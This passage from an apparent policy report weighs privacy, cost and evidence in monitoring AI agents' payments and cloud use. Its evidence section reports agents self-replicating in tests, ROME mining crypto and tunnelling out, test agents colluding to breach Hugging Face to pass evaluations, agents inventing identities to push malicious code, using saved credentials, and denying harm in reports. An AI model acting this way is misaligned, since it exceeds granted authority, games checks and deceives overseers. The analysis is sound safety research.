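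None of this forbids monitoring. The regulation recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest, and legislators can require a bank to keep records. But a company that logs purchases to catch fraud can't simply hand the log to its advertising department, because the new use must be compatible with the original one.

Agents fit these rules badly. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a July note from France's council on AI and digital affairs that the data protection authority also published, explains why. An agent does many kinds of tasks, so its purpose is hard to state in advance. It may draw on emails, files and browsing history to anticipate what the user wants, and the company may struggle to show that it needed them all. Several agents may each keep a separate memory, so a user who deletes a sensitive file can't easily tell whether every copy is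 gone or which company to ask.

Other regulators have similar worries. Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor in November 2025 and from the British, Spanish and Turkish authorities in early 2026. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned that companies might define agents' purposes too broadly and that agents might infer sensitive facts without anyone intending it. It also listed the concentration of personal information in assistants as a new risk. The ICO's executive director, William Malcolm, said in its *AI'll get that* (2026) that people needed assurances about their data before they could trust agents with it.

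Data protection law is also a reason to keep logs. The law firm Osborne Clarke argues that an organisation that can't reconstruct where an agent sent personal data will struggle to show that it followed the rules. Spain's supervisory authority wants agents to be traceable, but its guidance also recommends strict retention periods and selective limits on logging. Storing data "just in case" can break the law, as Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains, and excessive logs can themselves become intrusive monitoring.

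The two aims are compatible if the organisation keeps a short-lived log of its own agent's actions. They conflict when many companies keep everything for years under a safety scheme because nobody knows which entry will matter. The Spanish guidance gives limited help to the man with Parkinson's, because the AEPD wrote it for organisations and left out agents that people use at home.

### What a company's cloud bill reveals

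The GDPR protects people, so it does little for a company whose records identify no one. Yet those records can expose trade secrets. If the crop-insurance firm's agent rents forty machines on the night after a hailstorm, a rival who saw only the billing log could guess that the firm was about to change its prices. Rentals in a new region might reveal an expansion, and a sudden fall in use a cancelled project.

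Payments for data can be just as informative. Repeated payments from the insurer's wallet for one state's weather data would suggest that the insurer planned to sell cover there. *A402* (2026), which proposes a more private way to pay, says that the public record of x402 transactions compromises business privacy.

The company holding the records may be a competitor, since large cloud firms sell software that rivals their customers' products. The European Commission investigated Amazon's use of independent sellers' private data in its own retail business, and in 2022 it accepted Amazon's binding promise to stop. A cloud company that compiled a log to look for rogue agents would similarly need to keep it from the staff who plan its products.

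Companies also have a legal reason to limit who sees their agents' logs. Trade-secret law in the US and the EU protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An insurer that sent its agent's full record to every supplier, without requiring them to keep it confidential, could weaken its claim to that protection.

### Banks and clouds hold the records already

Monitoring would link, analyse and report records that companies mostly hold already. The bank knows about the pharmacy and the cloud company knows about the forty machines, so supporters can reply that using those records to look for dangerous agents would seem to reduce privacy only a little further. That reply is fair about holding the records but weaker about the new uses monitoring would make of them.

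Linking records does the most damage in the Parkinson's example. The bank's list alone suggests a man who shops a lot and has joined a gym. Combined with the model company's list of items and the facilitator's web address, it reveals a probable diagnosis. A cloud company looking for split rentals also has to link accounts, but only its own, and it doesn't need records from the pharmacy or the gym.

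Software that scores every purchase produces a new judgement about the customer, which may be wrong, from payment records that a bank might otherwise store for years without anyone looking at them. Banks already score card payments for fraud and money laundering, so one more check on the same data would add little new information. Scanning the model company's log for suspicious purchases would add far more, because that log contains the user's own words.

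Reporting passes the judgement to others who can act on it, such as the police, a regulator or other suppliers who might then refuse the customer. The customer may never find out. US law forbids a bank that reports a suspicious payment to the government from telling the person concerned, so a user whose agent prompted the report would have no chance to explain the purchase.

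## The commercial case: what compliance duties cost legitimate agents and their suppliers

A supplier can turn away a customer it has no reason to suspect because checking that customer would cost more than the sale is worth. The case for light duties on agents begins with this problem. Verifying a customer can take the same work whether the customer then spends two cents or two million dollars, so the cost falls hardest on small sales and small sellers. Agents can make purchases too small for a person to bother with, such as one weather reading or a minute of processing. A duty that costs more than the purchase would end both honest and dishonest trade of this kind. Large companies already employ compliance staff and could absorb the work, but smaller rivals might stop serving agents. That would leave more records with the few big companies that worry privacy advocates most.

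### A one-dollar check on a two-cent purchase

Suppose a seller charges two cents for a weather reading, and verifying an agent and the firm behind it costs one dollar. The table compares two arrangements. In one, every seller accepts the same check. In the other, the agent moves to a new seller after every ten payments, and each new seller repeats the check.

| Payments | Total spent on data | Cost if all sellers share one check | Cost if each new seller repeats it |
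|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.20 | $1 (500% of spending) | $1 (500%) |
| 1,000 | $20 | $1 (5%) | $100 (500%) |
| 100,000 | $2,000 | $1 (0.05%) | $10,000 (500%) |

The cost of a shared check becomes trivial relative to the cost of the data as the agent buys more. Repeated checks cost five times as much as the data however much the agent buys, because the ratio depends on the number of payments per check. The agent would have to buy 50 readings from one seller before the check cost no more than the data, and 1,000 before it cost only 5 per cent as much. Agents would therefore do best to stay with one large supplier, and a new seller would have to spend a dollar on a check to make its first two-cent sale.

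How much a check adds to the cost of a purchase depends heavily on the price. The x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted averaged about 32 cents, so one $1 check for every ten payments would add 31 per cent. A $1 check on a $200 card purchase would add half a per cent. Cost is therefore a strong objection to checking every buyer of cheap data, but a weak one to checking shoppers' agents. Little of the x402 traffic is clearly real trade, so most of the business at stake has yet to develop.

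The cost also depends on what the check involves. Software might verify a signed credential for a fraction of a cent, while a person examining company documents could cost far more than a dollar. If the agent had to repeat the check whenever it changed its model or tools, as Gong proposes, the cost would recur.

### What checks cost banks and the customers they drop

Banks have carried similar duties for decades under anti-money-laundering laws. Some of the largest cost figures come from companies that sell tools to compliance managers. A 2023 Forrester Consulting survey, commissioned by one such company, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, put worldwide spending on compliance with financial-crime rules at about $206 billion a year. Forrester extrapolated that figure from what compliance managers said they spent.

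The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied fewer banks more closely. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), it estimated that 11 banks' direct compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. Compliance took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest. Verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 per cent of the cost on average, and reporting suspicious and other activity for 28 per cent. The sample is too small to represent thousands of banks, but the pattern fits the claim that these duties weigh more on small firms. Most small banks could survive the extra burden, but a two-person data seller would find it much harder to absorb.

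Direct costs exclude the losses of customers whom banks drop. If a bank earns $300 a year from a small business and expects to spend $500 reviewing it, the bank saves money by closing the account, even if the business is honest. Critics call this de-risking. GAO surveyed banks along the south-west border of the United States for *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) and estimated that 80 per cent had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. The same proportion had limited or refused accounts for customers in high-risk categories because those customers drew closer scrutiny from regulators. The survey doesn't show how many of the customers were criminals, and a border region with a heavy cash trade isn't typical. But a small cloud host that had to vet every agent would face the same choice and might ban them all.

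Some companies, including Amazon and United Airlines, already ban agents without any law requiring it. Websites have long struggled to tell honest automated buyers from ticket touts and thieves. Imperva, which sells bot-blocking software, estimated that malicious bots produced 37 per cent of web traffic in 2024 and other bots 14 per cent. The estimate depends on Imperva's own definition of malicious, but it helps explain why a site might block everything that looks automated. Lawful purchases lost this way are hard to count, because a site that blocks an agent on arrival doesn't find out whether it was there to place an order.

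### The 2024 plan to identify foreign cloud customers

Cloud companies came close to having duties like a bank's in January 2024, when the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring them to identify their customers. Donald Trump had ordered the department in January 2021 to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, and an order from Joe Biden in October 2023 added duties on resellers and AI training. The concern was that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to others, sometimes through resellers that don't record who they are.

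The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to:

- establish whether each customer is foreign, along with anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or exercises substantial control over it
- collect each foreign customer's name, address, email, phone number and means of payment, including any crypto wallet, and verify the customer's identity before opening the account
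- record the network addresses from which the customer manages the account, with dates and times
- keep these records for at least two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it
- make sure that foreign resellers run the same kind of programme
- certify every year that their own programme is up to date
- report any foreign customer who trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks

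The duties applied to free trials as well as paid accounts. If a company couldn't verify someone, it needed a procedure for refusing the account, restricting it, watching it more closely or closing it.

The department wrote these provisions to trace foreign attackers, and they would have done little about an agent that exceeded the authority given to it by an honest, fully verified customer. The definition of powerful AI models comes closest to addressing that problem, because it lists the ability to evade human control through deception as one example of a dangerous capability. But the definition helped determine which training runs a company had to report, and it imposed no duty to monitor what agents rented.

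The department estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, but it couldn't put a value on the benefits. Much of the uncertainty about cost came from not knowing whom the rule would affect. The low figure covered a core group of companies, and the high figure covered whole industries that might resell cloud services. Four large providers dominated the market, but the department had no count of the small ones. It estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes, and that the average firm would spend 274 hours learning the rule and setting up and running a programme, then 91 hours a year on updates and certification.

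The department gave small firms no automatic exemption, reasoning that attackers could use even one unregulated small provider to harm the wider network. Any company could apply for an exemption by showing that it had a good programme for deterring abuse, but preparing the application would take work.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group mostly of small and medium-sized firms such as web hosts and data centres, told the department that its cost estimates were far too low. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. A cost of $1 million works out to $500 per customer for a host with 2,000 customers, but only 50 cents for a host with two million.

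The coalition also cited a 2022 Fenergo survey of banks, in which a single customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The department's estimate of 20 minutes worked out to $39. Neither coalition figure is strong evidence. The first is one company's forecast, in a document written to defeat the rule. The second comes from a firm that sells software for such reviews. Banks also have to understand how a corporate client makes its money, which the cloud rule didn't require. Even so, 20 minutes looks optimistic for a customer with several layers of owners in different countries. At $39 a check, an agent would have to buy 1,950 two-cent readings before its spending equaled the cost of identifying it.

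The coalition's argument about scope is harder to dismiss. A company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking the American ones too. The proposal defined a cloud service partly by whether customers could run software that was "not predefined", and the coalition argued that this could cover blogs and folders of family photos. The department had assumed that each firm would open 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year. The coalition replied that if the rule covered web hosting, it would apply to new websites, and nearly 200 million were already live.

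Resellers also worried that compliance might require them to share their customer lists with the company whose servers they resold, and that this company could then approach the customers directly.

Costs on this scale might be acceptable if the checks worked, but there was little evidence that they would. The coalition relied on a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee of telecommunications and technology executives. The committee thought identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers and expected the trade in stolen identities to grow to meet demand. Its members came from the industry that would bear the cost, and the committee acknowledged that it knew of no rigorous study of the trade-offs. The coalition added that customers who disliked the checks could move to foreign hosts, which might be more vulnerable to cyberattacks or pressure from foreign governments.

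The department took comments until 29 April 2024 but has not put the rule into force. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still gave its status as "processing consultation". AGORA, another database of AI rules, also lists it as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the rule's provisions on AI training.

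### The rule on remote access to advanced chips

A different duty to know cloud customers did take effect, through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force on 19 November. It requires a licence from anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them abroad, knowing that they will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same requirement applies if the companies' ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

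"A large amount" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on, so chips of different precision can be compared. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of the faster chips that have followed.

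The new limit is small by the AI industry's standards. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, judges that it covers almost any AI data centre. A US rule from January 2025, which the government never enforced and has now rescinded, treated shipments of up to 26,900,000 units a year to one buyer as low-risk (law firm Wiley, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, 2025). The two limits aren't strictly comparable, since the old one counted chips shipped and the new one counts computing power supplied to customers. Operators can't escape the new limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources over a network.

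To comply, a data centre must find out who ultimately owns its customers. Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre needs a licence if the start-up's ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, even if the start-up's registration, bank account and staff are all in Singapore. Ignorance may not be a defence, because "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look.

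The duty also continues after the chips arrive. A data centre that later starts serving such companies needs a licence when it crosses the threshold, and one already serving them has 90 days to get a licence. This is a marked change for the industry. The bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

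The rule is meant to stop companies from evading limits on chip exports by renting the same chips in a third country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It lists dangers including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but doesn't address agents that slip their users' control. If the crop-insurance firm's agent rented forty machines with eight H100s in each, it would use less than half the threshold amount, and the threshold wouldn't apply to an insurer with no parent in a listed country. The data centre could verify who owns the insurer and still not know that the firm had authorised only one machine.

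The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its cost, and the government is taking comments until 19 January 2027. It does spare some small firms. An independent host with fewer chips than the threshold can't cross it, whoever its customers are, so it has much less reason to investigate their parent companies. A safety rule could also set a threshold that exempts cheap data and ordinary server rentals, though it would have to suit the size of rental an unauthorised agent might want.

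### What suppliers could gain from identifying agents

Supporters of identification reply that critics who count its costs leave out the sales it can add. A bank may decline an honest payment from an agent it doesn't recognise, and a shop may block the agent. Card tokens offer some evidence that better identification helps. Visa estimated in 2024 that tokens had brought businesses more than $40 billion in extra online sales over a year and prevented $650 million in fraud. However, Visa sells the token service, and its figures cover all tokens, most of which had nothing to do with agents.

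A small rise in approved payments would cover the cost of checking an agent that makes expensive purchases. Suppose identifying an agent raises the share of its payments that banks approve from 90 to 93 per cent, and the seller makes $20 on each $200 sale. The seller gains an average of 60 cents per attempted purchase, so a one-dollar check pays for itself by the second. A seller of weather readings who is paid in stablecoins through x402 would not gain in this way, because no card-issuing bank can decline the payment. Identification also helps an agent only if the seller wants its business, and United could use the same credential to recognise agents and refuse them.

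Sharing the work would help the small seller more. The 2024 proposal allowed a reseller to adopt its supplier's identification programme by agreement, so a small firm would not have to design its own. For agents, a wallet company could check a customer once and vouch for that customer to every seller, which would lower the cost from the last column of the table to the one beside it. Sellers would have to trust the wallet company's check, and somebody would have to bear the loss when it was wrong. Sellers would also need to accept one another's credentials, which vendors have so far made incompatible. The wallet company might learn where each customer shopped, unless the credential worked without reporting back.

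Stablecoin issuers may soon have to do part of this work. In June 2026 five US agencies published FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposal to make issuers identify their customers as other financial institutions do. According to the law firm Troutman, the underlying law directs the Treasury to tailor the rules to each issuer's size and complexity, which partly answers the objection about small firms. But an issuer's direct customers are often exchanges and trading firms, so the issuer might not know an agent that got its tokens from an exchange. A data seller that wanted to identify such a buyer would have to ask someone else.

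Clear duties may also cost less than uncertainty about who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If sellers lost disputes over one in 50 of agents' $200 orders, they would lose an average of $4 per order. A standard record of the user's approval that prevented half of those losses would save $2 per order. But sellers can't be sure what such a record is worth, because the law on delegating payments to an agent is unsettled.

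The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's own submission supports this reply. The coalition complained that vague duties would push well-funded companies to collect too much and leave small ones in constant legal uncertainty. If the department went ahead, the coalition wanted precise definitions and "safe harbours", meaning steps a company could take to protect itself from penalties. It suggested letting cloud companies rely on customers' certifications about their own models when reporting AI training. A signed statement costs almost nothing to collect, which would suit an honest firm and its host, but an agent renting servers without permission could also sign one.

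## How strong is the evidence that agents acquire resources without permission?

The safety case for monitoring depends on how often agents do things nobody asked them to do, such as signing a false statement to rent servers. There are four kinds of evidence about this. Arguments can show that an agent would have a reason to acquire resources. Capability tests show whether an agent can acquire them when told to. Laboratory experiments show what an agent does unasked in a setting that researchers built. Observations of agents in use show what they do for real customers, which is closest to what a bank or cloud company would be looking for.

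### Why an agent might take more than its task needs

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue from instrumental convergence that even an agent with a harmless goal might want digital money to buy goods and services or hire people.

An agent could have an ordinary motive for acquiring resources without permission. Suppose the crop-insurance firm's hail model takes one server eight hours to run. If the work divides evenly, forty servers would finish it in 12 minutes. At $20 an hour per server, the bill is $160 either way. An agent trained to finish quickly would have a reason to start forty servers, even if the firm had authorised only one.

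But an agent won't necessarily try to get something just because it would be useful. Once the hail model has run, another server is no use to the agent, and renting one takes time and might lead the firm to shut the agent down. Many tasks have a natural end like this. Current models may also not weigh means against ends as the argument assumes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument only for "a sufficiently goal-directed agent", and researchers are still studying how far today's agents fit that description.

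This objection is weaker for open-ended instructions. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to grow its crypto holdings however it sees fit. More money always serves that goal, so the agent never has enough. The argument therefore gives more reason to worry about such an agent, or about one stuck on a hard task, than about one buying concert tickets.

### What agents can do when told to

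METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described "rogue replication" in 2024 as a distinct threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. A year later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench. It broke autonomous replication into four groups of skills:

- obtaining money and computing power
- copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of its developer's systems
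- installing the copy on other computers
- keeping the copy running

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks. The pass mark was a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which a model that succeeded in 7 per cent of independent attempts would have met. The tests also scored each skill separately, so passing them didn't show that a model could replicate from start to finish.

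The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent in other areas. It judges that the systems of the time could not combine the skills reliably, over long periods and in the real world.

Air and colleagues then combined several of the skills in one test. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI model there without human help.

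| Model | Released | Runs in which it didn't refuse | Share of those runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 of 82 | 33% |

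The models improved considerably within a year, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a working copy in only 15 per cent of all its runs. The models in the table didn't copy themselves, because their developers keep the weights private. They copied Qwen, a model that anyone can download. A small version of Qwen copied itself in 33 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse. In a separate trial, it spread from one machine to three others, in different countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

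These targets were easy to attack because each had one simple flaw and nobody was defending them. The researchers also rented the machines, so the agent never had to obtain the $14,400 a month needed to keep a copy running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), published a month earlier, noted that agents typically still depend on computing power that a human operator supplies.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the two studies they found on it had conflicting results. Their review covered models available up to mid-2025, and newer results have superseded it on whether models can replicate themselves. But their main reason for caution still applies, which is that none of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Air and colleagues' study has the same weakness, because it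 used undefended servers.

Outsiders may also learn less about replication in future. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped replication from the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a release.

### Mining on Alibaba's training servers

The best-known report of an agent taking resources without being asked concerns ROME, an agent that writes and runs software. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes ROME's training but devotes only a few paragraphs to the incident.

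Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by performing calculations. The team first suspected a badly configured system or an outside intruder.

But the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its records of the agent's activity and found that the traffic occurred while the agent was running code. The model's logs showed that it had started the actions that caused the traffic.

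According to the paper, the agent diverted processors from training to mining and, in one case, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested or needed for its tasks. The team concluded that such behaviour can arise spontaneously when developers use rewards to train an agent to use tools, and called it an "instrumental side effect". The team then created training examples to teach the model to avoid unsafe actions.

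The paper doesn't report how many episodes there were, what the agent was working on, how much it mined or who would have received the coins. "Instrumental" could mean that the agent mined to get money for its task, or only that mining was a by-product of the training. It also isn't certain that ROME was responsible, because the paper describes the incident while explaining how the team generated training examples, and other models produced some of those.

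A later post on X, which readers took to come from Alibaba, gave a more mundane explanation. It said the team had asked a model to investigate unusual processor use on a server, and the model had simulated a mining program so that there would be something suspicious to find. It also said this all happened inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. That account is hard to reconcile with the paper, which says the conduct went outside the sandbox and had nothing to do with the task.

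The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Axios (*This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*). If the paper is right, this is a clear case of an agent taking computing power without permission, but if the post is right, the model misjudged how to carry out an assignment. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the logs.

### Two tests that reached real targets

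Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are better documented. In the first, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes it had meant to isolate. Some agents had tasks they could not solve. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one of them had opened. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the agents reached its internal data and service credentials.

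Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI identified its own models as the source (Willison, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) then spent six days in total at OpenAI examining what had happened for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the attack seems to have grown mainly out of attempts to understand the program that scored the test. The agents took credentials without permission, but apparently to pass a test rather than to build up resources for later.

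The second incident took place at AISI, which ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left accounts behind for other agents, and some of those agents found and used them. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymising network and contained the incident within about an hour.

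AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the agent's scope. But some agents exceeded their scope even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge within it. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it found no evidence of real-world harm.

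### Initiative, misuse and error in everyday use

Few reports from everyday use involve an agent seeking resources on its own initiative. Marino and Juels describe two expensive crypto payments, but neither agent was trying to gain anything. An attacker planted instructions that made an agent called AIxbt send away $100,000. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, mistakenly sent tokens worth $450,000 when it tried to tip someone $100.

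Wang and colleagues give the best available count. They collected reports of harmful actions by agents from January 2025 to October 2026, checked them against the most detailed sources they could open, and kept 199 incidents. Of these, 72 caused harm in the wild, 62 of them without an attacker. The most common causes in the wild were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23 incidents), and using powers that nobody had thought to limit (21). In 10 incidents, agents went beyond the scope of their task.

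The researchers call that last cause "goal overreach", and it is the closest match to an agent acting on its own initiative. It accounts for 27 of the 199 incidents, and 21 of those 27 took place in developers' own tests. None of the catalogue's ten incidents in payments and trading or two in cloud operations was goal overreach. The catalogue's rules also excluded research prototypes, so a case like ROME's would not appear.

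The count of two cloud incidents is too low, because the researchers classified many cloud accidents under coding agents. For instance, Anthropic's coding agent deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online learning community, after using an out-of-date record of what was running. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and recreated a cloud environment. Both agents did more than their users wanted, but they destroyed computing resources rather than acquiring them.

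In September 2026, the Australian government began investigating an OpenAI agent that had accessed government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation offline and tested five current models. In 14 of 15 sessions, the model entered a restricted area using a sign-in that the browser had saved. No model did so in 30 comparison sessions without the hazard. An agent can therefore use credentials without permission simply because they are available.

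Larger counts are less informative. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, which relays a Guardian story, cites nearly 700 real-world cases of agents acting against users' orders between October 2025 and March 2026, and a five-fold rise in reports. That total covers any kind of disobedience, not just unauthorized resource acquisition, and reports would rise with the number of users even if agents behaved no worse.

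Automatic databases can also mislabel cases. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is a machine-written entry that cites a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot to explain the label it gives ROME. Axios mentioned such a lawsuit in its story about ROME, which may have caused the confusion.

### Which records would have shown each case

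The table gives a judgement on whether each type of record would have revealed the problem. "Internal log" here means any record of actions kept by the agent's operator, its cloud provider or the system the agent entered.

| Case | Payment | Cloud bill | Network traffic | Internal log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining on Alibaba's servers | No | Perhaps, as higher running costs | Yes, and it raised the alarm | Yes, it linked the traffic to the agent |
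| Attack on Hugging Face | No | Unlikely | Probably | Yes, including the agents' messages |
| False identities in AISI's test | Unlikely | No | Yes, and it raised the alarm | Yes, in the records of each run |
| DataTalks.Club deletion | No | Only as a drop in use | Unlikely | Yes, in the cloud's activity log |
| Australian health portals | No | No | Perhaps | Yes, but perhaps under the user's own sign-in |
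| Mistaken $450,000 transfer | Yes, on the blockchain | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Air and colleagues' replication test | No | Perhaps, as a charge for outgoing data | Yes, as a very large transfer | Yes |

Only the mistaken transfer would have stood out in a payment record, and by the time it appeared there, it was too late to reverse. In the cases closest to deliberate acquisition, the agents used computers they already had, created accounts or broke into other systems, so monitoring purchases would not have detected any of these cases. Alibaba and AISI, which were running the agents themselves, found the problem by monitoring their own networks, without examining any customer's spending.

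The pattern partly reflects how researchers set up their tests. They gave the agents computers but generally had no reason to give them a payment card or a wallet. An agent with a payment method and a hard task might rent more computing resources. If the insurer's agent did so, the cloud bill would still total $160, and only the list of machines would show that it had rented forty servers instead of one.

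Wang and colleagues' experiments also support relying on records that the agent doesn't write. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did the same in 18 of 49 such sessions.

### How often it happens and how much harm it does

Nobody has a reliable rate for everyday use, because the catalogue counts only reported incidents and no one knows how many tasks agents completed over the same period. The catalogue also favours dramatic failures, such as a deleted database, because a user might never notice one extra server on a long bill. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from outside, adds that a more capable agent may learn to leave fewer traces. The lack of known cases in payments and cloud rental is therefore some evidence, but not strong evidence, that such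 cases are rare.

In AISI's test, 8 per cent of runs contained an unsanctioned action. All but one of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. That rate comes from a hacking challenge with filters off and open internet access, and the runs weren't fully independent because some agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. It can't be used to estimate how often agents that buy tickets or weather data take unsanctioned actions.

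Wang and colleagues counted 13 reported incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, though many more people were using agents by then. Their tests show that current models still make many of the reported mistakes. Five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions, compared with at most 1 per cent when the researchers removed the hazard.

The harm so far consists mostly of lost data, exposed information and breached systems. No case here involves an agent that paid for its own servers and kept itself running outside a test, so concern about that outcome rests on the argument about resources and on tests in which researchers told agents to replicate. The largest sum that left an agent's wallet in these cases was $450,000, which Lobstar Wilde sent while trying to leave a $100 tip.

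## How many false alarms would monitoring raise?

If few agents acquire resources without permission (a low base rate), most alarms will be false, even from a very accurate detector. When nearly all agents are honest, wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false alarms.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the problem with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among 10,000 people, the test would probably identify the one patient, but it would also flag about 100 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

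Axelsson then considered software that looks for intruders on a small computer network. The network logs a million records a day, and two break-ins account for about 20 of them. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would have to flag no more than one innocent record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it flagged one in 1,000, about 2 per cent of its alarms would be right. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach the lower rate and still catch most intrusions. Axelsson assumed the number of break-ins, but the result would be similar for any rare event.

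### Ten agents in ten million

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged agent really has acquired resources without permission:

probability = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of real cases the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate, the share of innocent agents it flags.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million agents are active in a month and 10 of them acquire resources without permission. Suppose also that a detector catches 99 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would raise about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in a thousand would be correct. At 30 minutes per alert, review would take about 5,000 hours, a month's work for about 30 people.

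Nobody knows how many such agents there are. If there were 1,000, about one alert in 11 would be correct, and if there were one, about one in 10,000 would be. In the table, the number of agents stays at 10 and the detector varies.

| Detector | Real cases caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 hours |
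| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 7 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 5,000 hours |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 500 hours |
| The original detector plus an independent second check | 8.9 | 100 | 1 in 12 | 55 hours |

These figures assume that the detector judges each agent once a month. If it judged every payment separately with the same false positive rate, ten million agents making 100 payments each would set off a million false alarms. An honest agent that made 1,000 payments would have a 63 per cent chance of setting off at least one, if the errors were independent.

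### Adding a second check

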